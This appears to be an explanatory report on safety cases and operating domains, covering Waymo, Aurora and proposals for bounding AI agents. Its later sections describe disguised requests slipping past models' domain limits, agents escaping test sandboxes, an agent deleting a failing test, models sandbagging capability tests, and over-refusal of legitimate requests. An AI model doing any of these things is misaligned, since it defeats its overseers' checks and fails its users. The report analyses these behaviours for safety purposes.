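Waymo usually answers such criticism with its overall crash record. In June 2026, it reported more than 170 million autonomous miles and roughly 13 times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers (AutoConnectedCar, *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries*, 2026). By November, it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes (Brian Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

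Even over 170 million miles, a comparison of serious crashes depends on small numbers. Suppose, with invented counts, that human drivers would have had 39 serious-injury crashes over that distance and Waymo had three, a 13-fold reduction. With a count of three, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is about 0.6 to 8.8, so the real reduction could be anywhere from about fourfold to sixtyfold. Estimates for all injury crashes are more precise because there are more of them.

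Raw crash counts can make a growing fleet look less safe than it is. Crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

A low crash rate is compatible with repeated failures around school buses. Waymo reported no collisions from the recalled fault, so its passes added nothing to the crash figures. Even if they had caused crashes, the average would have barely moved. Suppose that encounters with stopped school buses account for 1 in 1,000 of the injury crashes human drivers cause. Suppose also that Waymo is ten times as dangerous as a human in those encounters and has 82% fewer injury crashes everywhere else. Its rate relative to human drivers would be:

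0.999 × 0.18 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.19

The company could then still report 81% fewer injury crashes overall, and the figure would be true.

A safety case that relied on the average would therefore need separate SPIs for situations like these, each with its own measure of exposure. For buses, the SPI could be illegal passes per 10,000 encounters. If the fleet met 3,000 stopped buses a week (an invented figure) and the threshold were one pass per 10,000, four passes in four weeks would be more than three times the permitted rate. A fleet exactly at the threshold would have four or more passes in that time only about 3% of the time. The developer would have a clear warning within a month, before anyone was hurt. Amy Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that NHTSA is also planning to test specific driving abilities.

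Exposure matters just as much when comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers around school buses. Waymo told Fox Business that its November 2025 update had made its cars better than humans at this. An assistant chief of the district's police gave FOX 7 Austin a less favorable comparison. He said the district had issued more than 7,000 violations to all drivers, but about 98% of those who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. Neither statement settles which is better, because a fleet meets far more buses than one driver does and a fair comparison requires the number of illegal passes per encounter for both.

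A benchmark can also hide a problem. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to its model, an attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison covers only how fast the car reacted, because it assumes the human was approaching at the same speed. A careful driver might have been going slower past a school at drop-off time, and NHTSA is investigating how the vehicle was meant to behave there.

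### Ten times safer on average and never worse in one domain

Families for Safe Streets, an American group that supports crash victims, has proposed a "Gain & Guard Rule" for driverless systems, which its policy counsel, Marco Conner, explains in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*. A system would have to be at least ten times as safe as human drivers on average across all its ODDs, and at least as safe as they are in each one. The second requirement would prevent a developer from using good results in easy conditions to make up for bad results in hard ones.

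Whether Waymo meets the first half depends on which crashes count. Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes, a factor of 20, and 82% fewer injury crashes, a factor of about 5.6. Conner wants independent verification of such data.

The second half depends on how finely a regulator divides the domains. If "Austin's streets in daylight" is one domain, its overall crash rate could hide the school bus problem. If each domain is very small, some will look worse than human driving by chance alone. Suppose there are 100 domains, human drivers would average one crash in each, and the driverless vehicles are twice as safe everywhere. About nine domains would still record two or more crashes and appear worse than human driving. The rule would need a minimum exposure for each domain, or a statistical test that allows for the number of comparisons.

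The group also proposes that regulators respond to persistent traffic violations in steps, up to suspending a company's permission to operate. This fits the school bus case better because passing stopped school buses would count even when nobody was hurt, so a regulator would not have to wait for enough crashes to compare domains.

### The case for rapid correction

A company that controls a whole fleet can correct every vehicle in it at once. Waymo installed its school bus update on 3,067 vehicles in under two weeks, and it took its vehicles off freeways one day after the Bay Area incidents. Five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo in Austin on 12 January, and a software update can't correct their driving. Waymo also recalled its software although it reported no collisions from the school bus fault. One could reasonably see this as the regime working as intended, because field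 data contradicted a claim and the company restricted or changed the vehicles before anybody was injured.

This is a good argument for monitoring fleets, but it is weaker if the corrections don't hold. A fast update may remove one cause of a failure and leave others. In both cases the same type of violation happened again, which the sixth of Ratiu and colleagues' meta-SPIs is meant to catch.

It also takes time to find out whether a correction has worked. Between the launch of freeway rides and 18 May 2026, Waymos entered closed construction zones on at least three days, or about once every 62 days. Days are a better unit than vehicles because seven cars that meet the same cones on the same night are not independent tests. To show with 95% confidence that the June update had lowered this rate, the fleet would have had to drive about 187 days without another case. The Burlingame incident came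 133 days after freeway driving resumed.

California's ban shifts the burden of proof to Waymo, since it stays in place until the company demonstrates effective corrective action. Koopman welcomed it in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) as "more of a firm hand than we've seen before". Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, ready to brake, and it could use those drives to seek out construction zones. If the test cars met closures ten times as often as the taxis, they could gather the equivalent of 187 days' evidence in under three weeks.

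## Aurora's audited safety case and the alternatives regulators are choosing

Outsiders had to infer from Waymo's recall reports which safety claims had failed. Aurora, an American company whose driverless trucks haul freight in Texas and nearby states, has published the upper levels of its safety case. In 2026 it also paid an outside firm to review the case.

### The claims and how Aurora closes them

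The top claim is that Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

- Proficient: the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- Fail-safe: it is acceptably safe when something breaks.
- Continuously improving: the company evaluates and resolves every safety issue it identifies that poses an unreasonable risk.
- Resilient: the vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and in unavoidable events.
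- Trustworthy: the company itself can be trusted.

In its slides, Aurora (2024) counts 460 claims under these headings, 239 of them under "proficient". The public version shows only the top four levels. One published claim is that Aurora measures and analyses SPIs and uses them to monitor safety. That claim could be true even if the SPIs showed poor safety performance, because it concerns the process and not the results.

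Aurora adapts this framework to each use. Its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that a truck with a human operator needs claims about the operator's training and ability to take control. A driverless truck needs other claims instead.

When a requirement passes its tests, Aurora updates the evidence and closes the related claim. When a requirement fails, the company can fix the problem or reduce the risk, or its Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, can accept the risk. A "closed" safety case may therefore include known risks. This is normal in safety engineering, since no truck is free of risk, but the public can't see which risks the board accepted or why.

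### The domain at launch and afterwards

Aurora closed its first driverless safety case and began regular deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. The first runs took place in daylight, according to Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Begins Nighttime Driverless Truck Runs Between Dallas and Houston*. The trucks could drive in sustained winds up to 25 mph and gusts up to 35 mph. They cruised at 65 mph and could reach 75 mph to merge or overtake.

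The launch ODD was narrower than the main list of conditions in Aurora's safety report might suggest. The list includes three states, night driving and light to medium rain, but it covers where Aurora expected its trucks to drive themselves at launch and during 2025, including trips with an operator on board. According to a later page, driverless trips in bad weather were still to come.

Most of the later changes appear in three of Aurora's letters to investors: *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) and *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

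| Date | Addition to the driverless ODD |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Night driving |
| October 2025 | Fort Worth to El Paso, 600 miles, westbound only |
| January 2026 | Rain, fog and heavy wind; El Paso to Fort Worth; El Paso to Phoenix and back |
| March 2026 | Dallas to Laredo and back |
| Planned as of May 2026 | More severe rain; all complex construction scenarios on its highway routes |

The El Paso route shows why a new route needs new evidence even if the truck stays the same. Dust storms are common in parts of west Texas and can cut visibility within moments, so Aurora had to validate how its trucks respond to them. The trucks slow down and, if their sensors degrade too far, pull over or leave the highway.

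Aurora had a strong commercial reason to widen the ODD, because bad weather limited its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. But most of the 250,000 driverless miles it had reported by January 2026 came before the trucks could drive in rain without an operator, so they are weak evidence about driving in rain. The Laredo route was ready six weeks after supervised runs began. That may be reasonable if the road resembles those Aurora already knew, but the six weeks were in late winter, so the runs did not test the trucks in summer storms.

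Aurora still keeps its trucks off icy roads, which the 2025 safety report classes as "known-unsafe". Ice could also form during a trip, as with snow in UL's example. The report says that a truck will look for a safe place to stop if conditions fall outside its ODD, but it does not estimate how often that happens or how risky such a stop would be for a loaded truck on ice.

### The indicators Aurora discloses

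Aurora's safety report uses hard braking to illustrate SPIs. A single hard stop may be good driving, since it may prevent a crash. Aurora watches for a rate of hard braking that rises or departs from past experience, and then looks for the cause. The report also lists data Aurora may use, such as reaction times, distance from other road users, system faults, inspection results and measures of safety culture.

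The list contains no values or thresholds and does not link each measurement to a claim, so by Koopman and Kane's definition the measurements are metrics and not yet SPIs. Aurora may well have the missing parts in its private documents.

A growing ODD makes it harder to compare present performance with past performance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Aurora's trucks brake hard twice per 1,000 miles in dry weather and four times in rain. If 40% of their driving were then in rain, the fleet's rate would rise from 2 to 2.8 although nothing was wrong. If engineers raised the threshold to 3 in response, they could miss a fault that pushed the rate to 2.8 in a dry month. Aurora would need separate thresholds for dry and wet roads.

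Aurora also reports simulating real fatal collisions involving human-driven heavy trucks on the Dallas to Houston route from 2018 to 2022. In 29 of them, its software could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and Aurora reports that the software would have prevented all 29. This is encouraging, but the sample includes only cases in which a human driver failed, so the method can't find crashes that a human would avoid and the software would cause.

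### What Edge Case reviewed

In the first quarter of 2026, Aurora hired Edge Case, an engineering firm that specialises in autonomous systems. Over three months, the firm reviewed the structure of the entire safety case and a sample of claims that it chose itself. It compared Aurora's work with UL 4600, ISO 26262, guidance from NHTSA and the AVSC, and other standards. It concluded that the safety case was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

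The verdict is favourable, but the announcement does not state that the safety case conforms to UL 4600, give the sample size or list any weaknesses. Three months of work on hundreds of claims would normally reveal at least a few things to improve.

A sample's size limits what reviewers can learn from it. Suppose the case has 460 claims, as in the 2024 slides, and the reviewers picked 50 at random. If 25 claims rested on poor evidence, the sample would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. If only one claim were false, the reviewers would miss it 89% of the time. One false claim, such as that a vehicle stays stopped for a school bus, can be enough to cause harm. Reviewers can do much better by choosing the claims that matter most or look weakest, and Edge Case may have done so.

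The review still went further than some earlier audits. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo creates, supports and manages the claims in its safety case, and confirmed that the process followed an AVSC best practice and an international standard (Waymo, 2025). TÜV SÜD had also audited Aurora's safety management system in 2024. An audit of a process can show that a company handles its claims carefully, but it is not designed to check whether a particular claim about school buses is true.

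Reviewers also have no settled method for assessing the content of a safety case. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) notes that developers have put considerable effort into building safety cases, but that systematic ways of evaluating them "remain underdeveloped". Two competent firms could therefore review the same case and reach different conclusions.

### The ties between Aurora and its assessor

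Aurora paid for the review, and its chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Aurora says Urmson took no part in selecting the project and did not review or influence the findings, according to Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case*.

If that is accurate, it rules out direct interference, but the reviewers still had an incentive to be lenient because they knew a critical report would embarrass both a client and one of their own directors. UL 4600 allows this, as it accepts even an assessor employed by the developer. Aurora therefore did more than the standard requires, but a review by a firm without Urmson on its board would have been more convincing.

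Edge Case also has close ties to the standard. It appears to be Edge Case Research renamed, since its web address still uses that company's initials. Koopman and Wagner were executives at Edge Case Research when work on UL 4600 began, and people from Aurora sat on the panel that approved the text. This gives the reviewers unusual expertise, but it also means that the developer, the assessor and the standard come from the same small circle and may share blind spots.

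### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can read Aurora's upper-level claims and its routes and watch live streams of some of its trucks, but they cannot read the full safety case, the SPI thresholds or Edge Case's detailed findings. The Truck Safety Coalition, an American campaign group, complained to the federal government about "such a scarcity of information", according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*.

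The crash record is easier to check, though it is still short. In April 2026 Aurora passed 370,000 driverless miles with no collisions "attributed" to its system, which excludes any collision Aurora blames on someone else. Federal rules require the company to report crashes, so regulators can check the count, but the mileage is Aurora's own figure. An observer also rode in some of the trucks at a partner's request. Aurora planned to drop the observer with its second-generation trucks. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reported in July that those trucks had arrived.

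If the 370,000 miles were all comparable, they would rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate worse than one attributed collision per 124,000 miles. They provide almost no evidence about deaths. To support a limit of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the trucks would need to drive about 300 million miles without one. By October 2026 they had driven just over 500,000 miles, according to a company figure repeated in *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* (Financial Express).

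Aurora says its busiest trucks are on course for 225,000 miles a year. At that pace, the 200 trucks it wanted by the end of 2026 would need nearly seven years to cover 300 million miles, while the 30,000 it hopes for by 2030 would need about 16 days. By then the trucks would already be in mass use, as Strigini noted of driverless cars.

### Who makes any of this compulsory

Under US federal rules, Aurora's safety report is a self-assessment that NHTSA encourages but does not require, and compliance with UL 4600 is voluntary. States can add their own conditions. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that California began permitting tests of heavy driverless trucks in August 2026, that Aurora was among the first companies approved, and that the Teamsters union is suing the state's DMV over the new rules.

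The European Union already requires several of the same elements. Its Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to describe the ODD, pass an audit of their safety management system and report safety problems after launch. A draft United Nations regulation would extend this approach to many more countries and require a safety case. A UN expert group agreed on the draft in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body, which was due to vote on it in June.

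These rules rely on type approval, in which a government authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. The authority, or a technical service it has designated, examines the evidence and can refuse, whereas Aurora's reviewers had no power to stop a truck. Type approval does not solve the problem of independence, though, because manufacturers pay for the assessment. They can also look for the most accommodating authority, since countries that apply a UN regulation generally accept each other's approvals.

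The United States has no type approval for cars and trucks. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be "stated in objective terms". A rule requiring a convincing safety case would be hard to write that way, because somebody has to judge whether the argument is convincing. This may be one reason NHTSA's July 2026 plan is for objective tests of driving competence.

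China has written operating limits into its permits. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two car models for level 3 driving on specified roads. One could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Limits like these are easy to enforce because an inspector can check a car's speed and location without reading its safety case, but a car can stay within them and still drive badly.

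### Safety cases or tests

Supporters of safety cases argue that fixed rules fit badly with new technology. For example, federal rules require a truck driver who stops on the shoulder to set out warning triangles around the vehicle, which a driverless truck cannot do. Aurora needed an exemption to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. In a safety case, the developer would claim that approaching drivers get enough warning, and could support that claim with evidence about triangles, beacons or anything else.

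The dispute over the exemption also shows what critics dislike about this flexibility. The regulator accepted that beacons would probably be at least as safe as triangles, but truckers' and safety groups objected that the industry discloses too little. A published test, such as the distance at which drivers notice the warning, would at least have given both sides a common measure to debate.

Tests also let regulators compare companies. UL 4600 lets each developer define acceptable risk, so two companies can both have sound safety cases but very different crash rates. If both companies' vehicles drive the same test course, anyone can see which ones stop for a pedestrian. Developers also know in advance what they have to achieve, and regulators can repeat the test after every software update.

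Tests cover only a tiny fraction of the combinations of conditions that Koopman and Fratrik describe, whether a regulator runs 50 scenarios or 500. Developers can also tune their software to a published test. Even a test that a vehicle always passes reveals little about rare failures. If a car stops correctly for a school bus 100 times out of 100, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Supporting a claim that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, which is feasible in simulation but hardly on a track.

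A test can also miss a fault by ending too early. Waymo's faulty software could stop for a school bus and then drive on, so it would have passed a test that ended when the car stopped. Someone who had written down the full safety claim first would have been more likely to continue the test past that point.

A regulator could therefore use tests to check selected claims in a safety case. The developer would explain in the case why it expects the vehicle to be safe across its whole ODD, and the tests would give the regulator some results independent of that account. The regulator could choose some scenarios without notice, as Edge Case chose its own sample. Using both methods would cost more than using either alone, and regulators would need staff who can read a safety case critically. Neither method would reliably catch a rare failure before launch, so field reporting would still be necessary.

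### Whether the standard prevents crashes

No published study seems to have measured whether conforming to UL 4600 reduces crashes. The argument for the standard relies on reasoning about how accidents happen and on experience with safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Such a study would be difficult at present. Developers do not have to announce that they conform, so a researcher could not reliably tell which companies do. There are also few companies to compare, and those that choose to follow a demanding standard may already be more careful than the others.

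Testing whether conformance reduces crashes would also require a very large amount of driving. Suppose serious crashes usually happen once per million miles and conformance lowers that rate by 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 350 million miles from vehicles that conform and as many from vehicles that don't. By June 2026 even Waymo had driven only about half the distance needed for one group.

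Near misses and traffic violations are more common than serious crashes, so a study of them could give an answer sooner. Developers would first have to define and count these events the same way, publish the miles driven in each type of condition, and say whether an assessor had found that they conform.

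## Stating an operating domain for general AI: two proposals

Aurora can describe its ODD by listing highways, hours and weather. A company that sells access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, has no such list, because its customers use the same model to plan holidays, summarise contracts and write software.

The idea of an ODD is still broad enough to apply to general AI. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) holds that any piece of software has an ODD based on its design, even a network link that handles 10 packets per second up to a stated level of interference. For a language model, the boundary is sometimes obvious. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) gives the example of a question about a cake recipe sent to a chatbot for internet faults, but warns that specifying the domain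 is "often not trivial".

Two proposals go into more detail. One is a taxonomy for people who assess the risks of AI systems. The other is a design for software that checks the domain while an AI agent works. (An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, over many steps, towards a goal.)

### Khlaaf's taxonomy

Heidy Khlaaf wrote the first proposal alone while she was in charge of machine-learning assurance at Trail of Bits, an American security company. The company issued it in March 2023, and a preprint bearing that date appeared in June 2026. In *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023), Trail of Bits said it wanted a framework that could apply to all AI-based systems.

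*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) criticises audits that examine a system's general properties without considering where people will use it. A general model has so many possible applications that nobody can evaluate its risks this way. Khlaaf compares the problem with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. An assessor should therefore carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

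Her taxonomy describes each use under five categories. Take an invented hospital assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages:

| Category | What it covers | Example for the hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, such as law, finance or human health | Human health; a law firm using the same model would need its own assessment |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including people whose data the system uses | The patient who wrote, and the nurse who approves the draft |
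| Vector | The part of the system or interface through which a hazard arises | An outdated drug leaflet in the training data |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability, language and race | Worse advice for patients who write in a second language |
| Assets | Data, computing power, tools, staff and money | Medical records that a reply could reveal to the wrong person |

The second category includes the precise role of any human in the loop. The nurse might be there to correct errors, to take responsibility, or merely as a "warm body" (the term used in Khlaaf's list). These roles support very different safety claims.

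Assessors work through the categories and record the hazards that arise from their combinations. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier that may mistake a cancer for something benign because its training data represent some skin tones poorly. Her template lists this hazard as critical in severity and probable in frequency. The assessors rate the hazard again after each fix until no unacceptable risk remains.

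Counting only the main entries in each list, there are 17 applications, 8 kinds of user, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, or 108,528 combinations. Fixing the application reduces this to 6,384. Most of those will be trivial, but someone has to identify which.

The taxonomy is useful for finding hazards, though it is closer to UL 4600's prompt elements than to an ODD. For example, the hospital must consider a patient's race but can't make it a condition for using the assistant. Khlaaf also does not explain how a system would detect that it had left its domain, or what it should do next. Her risk ratings need a probability for each hazard, but she leaves estimating these probabilities outside the paper's scope. She considers it an open problem because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

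Khlaaf connected the proposal to safety cases three months later in *Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, her comments to a US government agency. She argues that a claim about an AI system may be true only within a certain scope, so the developer must state that scope. She cites UL 4600 as an example of this approach but wants legislatures and regulators to help set the acceptable level of risk, which UL 4600 leaves to the developer.

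### Three layers of contracts for AI agents

The second proposal, from May 2026, uses assume-guarantee contracts. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of checks around an AI agent. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption, and each guarantee holds with some probability rather than with certainty.

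Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 3 p.m., check that the residents are well and have had enough to drink, bring water if necessary, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A language model turns this into a plan, which passes through the layers:

| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The request comes from an authorised person | The plan visits only authorised places, handles the water correctly and breaks no policy or ethical rule | Rejects a route through a bathroom with the camera on |
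| Operational | The user layer's guarantee holds | The robot stays inside its ODD, and any part of the plan outside it is blocked | Blocks Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | The robot is inside its ODD and within its speed limit | No collisions or excessive force, and a correction or safe stop if a limit is violated | Waits when a resident enters the corridor |

The operational layer uses sensor data to estimate the state of the world and compares the estimate with the ODD. This ODD covers the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, and context such as the time of day, as a vehicle's might. Bensalem and colleagues add governance (who may authorise what) and social norms such as privacy. For example, a corridor wide enough for the robot would still be outside its ODD during the hours when the care home bans robots there.

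If the robot is inside its ODD, the layer also sets its level of autonomy, the tools it may use, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. For instance, a dim corridor may be acceptable at a lower speed. If conditions get worse, the layer can restrict the plan, call a human or bring the robot to a minimal risk condition.

The same estimate of the world always produces the same decision, which makes the decisions easy to audit. But the estimate can be wrong. If the robot's sensors miss the sign on Room 15, the layer will let the robot in every time.

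### How the probabilities combine

Bensalem and colleagues count a run as safe only if all three guarantees hold. By the chain rule of probability:

P(safe) = P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given both)

With their illustrative figures, this is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857. If runs were independent, ten in a row would all be safe about 21% of the time. The layers check different things and don't back one another up, so a failure in any of them makes the run unsafe.

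A developer that knows only how often each layer fails can still calculate a worst case. If the layers fail on 5%, 10% and 8% of runs, for example, the worst case is that no two layers fail on the same run. Then 23% of runs are unsafe, so at least 77% are safe.

The paper mistakenly presents an upper bound as a second lower bound. The formula adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together, and with three pairs at 2% each, it comes to 83%. This includes an extra count of every run in which all three layers fail. Subtracting those runs (0.4% in the example) gives the exact figure, 82.6%. A developer that relied on 83% as a minimum would overstate the robot's safety.

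The exact figure of 82.6% also disagrees with the 85.7% from the chain rule, although both are supposed to describe the same robot, because the inputs are inconsistent. If the first two layers fail together in 2% of runs, the second factor in the chain rule must be about 0.916, not 0.94. The architecture does not depend on these figures, but a real safety case would have to rely on figures like them.

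### What the paper proves

Bensalem and colleagues claim that three layers are "structurally required". Their proof assumes that the system must check permission before the agent acts, check the ODD against the world as observed at the time, and check physical safety during the movement. They prove that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages either breaks one of these requirements or contains the three stages in hidden form.

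This follows almost directly from the requirements. A single program that made all three checks in order would count as a hidden three-layer design, so it could not be a counterexample. They object to hiding the stages on practical grounds, because nobody could audit each one separately. That seems right and is a reason to prefer three visible layers, but it doesn't show that other designs are unsafe.

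The requirements also fit a robot better than a coding agent, which often has to read the code before it can make a detailed plan. If the system checks permission before the agent has observed anything, it might have only "find the bug and fix it" to examine. It would need to check again whenever the plan changed.

It is still unclear whether anyone can measure the probabilities. The paper reports no experiments and describes estimation as an unsolved problem. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, and the same instruction can produce different plans, so methods that assume independent, identical trials do not apply directly. If one language model runs several layers, the same blind spot may cause them all to fail. Replacing the model means estimating the probabilities again from new runs, much as Chambers argues for vehicle software. The design also covers only single agents,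 so it does not address cases where one agent misleads another.

Some evidence supports checking agents' actions as well as their text. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark on which 16 agents averaged 68.4% for the safety of what they wrote but only 30.4% for the safety of what they did. They acknowledge that the gap has several possible causes and that it is consistent with their argument but doesn't prove it.

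### An illustrative ODD for a coding agent

Neither proposal contains a complete ODD for an agent that works only with software. The example below, for an agent that fixes bugs inside a company, is the author's own illustration and does not describe any company's product.

| Item | Stated condition | Software can enforce | Can only be assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | Three named code repositories, with changes kept on separate branches | Access to those repositories and branches | Code on a branch has no effect until somebody merges it |
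| Tools | Search code, edit files and run tests in an isolated container; no sub-agents | The list of permitted tools | The container has no way out |
| Network | One internal store of approved software packages | A firewall that allows one connection | The packages are harmless |
| Users | The company's own programmers | Login and access rights | The person logged in owns the account and means no harm |
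| Instructions | From the user only | Labels that mark file contents as data | The model ignores instructions hidden in files |
| Tasks | Bug fixes and tests; nothing that affects logins or payments | A ban on editing listed files | No other file affects logins or payments |
| Data | No customer records or live passwords | A scan for known formats | The scan misses nothing |
| Memory | Erased after each task | Deletion | The agent leaves no notes to itself in the code |
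| Task length | At most two hours and 200 tool calls | Both limits | The agent is reliable for that long |
| Exit detection | A blocked action, a scan result, a limit reached, or a second model's judgement that the work has drifted from the task | The first three triggers | The second model notices the drift |
| Fallback | Undo the unfinished edit, stop, revoke access, save a log and tell the user | Every step inside the container | The user reads the message, and the unfinished task does no harm |

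The table separates tools, network, memory and sub-agents because they carry different risks. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents under such rules, likewise recommends authorising each kind of access separately, according to the task and its possible side effects. It adds that these controls do not replace secure tools, robust models or careful deployment.

Software can enforce most of the limits on where the agent acts, as a geofence does for a taxi. It cannot enforce limits that depend on what people intend or what a text means. Enforcement can also fail, and in 2026 AI agents got out of several test environments that were supposed to be closed.

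An agent can also do harm without leaving this ODD. Suppose a programmer asks it to make a failing test pass, and it deletes the test. Every condition in the table still holds, just as Waymo's taxis were inside their ODD when they passed school buses. The developer would need a separate claim, with its own evidence, that the agent does not weaken tests.

### Open-ended language and disguised requests

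The fact that nobody can list everything a person might type does not by itself rule out ODDs for general AI. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every driving situation either. Developers still use ODDs for vehicles and try to cover the essential scenarios in their tests.

Measuring how close a request is to the boundary is the harder problem. For snowfall, a developer can set the limit safely below the rate at which the sensors fail. But "delete the old backups" and "delete the only backups" differ by one word and have very different consequences. Bensalem and colleagues face this problem with their proposal for contracts that weaken gradually, so that a small departure from an assumption reduces the guarantee only slightly. Such contracts need a measure of distance between behaviours, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that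 none yet exists for the range of meanings that language models handle.

A few limits on language are measurable. In another example from *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, a language model reads about a series of coin flips and works out which side is up, and an input with too many flips is outside the domain. For most other purposes, the best reply to the objection is to define the domain mainly by what the agent can access and do, as in the coding example. This works less well for a chatbot that gives medical or legal advice, because the text itself can cause harm.

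Adversaries are a more serious difficulty because, unlike the weather, they can disguise a request outside the domain as one inside it. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models stay inside a domain described in words. They gave each model written instructions for 21 specialised assistants, such as one that schedules medical appointments. They then asked exam questions outside the assistant's subject, both directly and rewritten to look like part of its job.

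The largest Qwen-3 model accepted 99% of legitimate English requests and refused 99% of the direct off-topic questions, but refused only 29% of the disguised ones. A Mistral model refused 76% of the disguised questions, though it also refused 27% of legitimate requests.

Lei and colleagues write that three leading open-weight models (models that anyone can download) failed to detect 12.24% of direct questions and 70.72% of disguised ones. The second figure should be about 83%, because their results show that the models' average refusal rate fell from 87.76% for direct questions to 17.04% for disguised ones. The 70.72 is the difference between those rates in percentage points. Bensalem and colleagues repeat the error when they justify the 90% success rate of their operational layer, although that rate assumes nobody is trying to deceive the system.

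These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Adding reminders to the prompt raised one model's score by 41%. The questions were also harmless. Lei and colleagues treat answering them as a sign that the developer has lost control of the assistant, but a model that helps with algebra when it should be booking appointments might still refuse something dangerous.

An adversary also undermines the reasoning in UL's snow example, which depends on snow being rare. If a disguised request succeeds 1 time in 100, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. A developer can make users log in, limit their attempts and keep valuable systems out of reach. These measures help inside a company, though the attacker there may be a stranger who has hidden instructions in a software package. The developer of a free public chatbot has fewer options.

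### The price of a narrow domain

A narrow ODD also gives up some of the generality that AI companies sell. Khlaaf answers that the model can stay general as long as each application has its own assessment. A hospital could then use the model for one task without the developer having to prove it safe for every conceivable task. Khlaaf also considers the full safety-case process too rigorous for uses where failure is not critical, so a holiday planner would not need to go through it.

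This works best when somebody is responsible for the application. If millions of people use one chatbot for whatever they like, some will ask about medical emergencies even if the provider declares them outside the domain. UL 4600's rule for snow would help here, because the provider would have to estimate how often such questions arrive and argue that the chatbot's response to them is acceptably safe, rather than just exclude them in the terms of service.

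Refusing to answer is not always acceptable, because someone describing symptoms of a heart attack needs to hear that they should call an ambulance. Stopping can also leave an agent's work in a dangerous state. If an agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database when it reaches its time limit, the company may have two incomplete copies. As a fallback, the agent might have to finish the transfer or restore the original, which would mean continuing to act outside the ODD.

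The care robot has a milder version of this problem. It can skip Room 15 and visit the other rooms, but the resident in Room 15 may still need water, so the system tells the caregiver. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a layer could block every action and still satisfy their definition of safety. A safety case for the robot would also need a claim about the harm caused by tasks it does not do.

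False alarms are also a problem. Suppose an assistant performs as well as the largest Qwen-3 model, and 1 in 100 of the requests it receives is off-topic and undisguised. Out of 10,000 requests, it would refuse about 99 of the 100 off-topic ones and about 94 legitimate ones, so nearly half of its refusals would be mistakes.

### Testing abilities instead

The main rival approach tests what a model can do at all, without fixing a domain. If a model cannot break into computer systems even with expert help, its developer doesn't need to list where it must not do so. Such a claim, if true, covers every user and language. It also remains true if somebody steals the model, whereas a thief can ignore an ODD.

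The claim assumes that testing reveals the model's full ability. Testers may write poor prompts, leave out a tool that a later user will add, or stop too soon. The model might also perform below its ability, deliberately or not. Even a well-run test can miss a rare success. If a model succeeds in 0.3% of attempts, there is a 74% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, but a user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

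A test also has stated conditions, such as the tools available, the time allowed and the number of attempts. "The model cannot do this" is therefore short for "the model did not do this under these conditions", which has the same weakness as a claim tied to an ODD.

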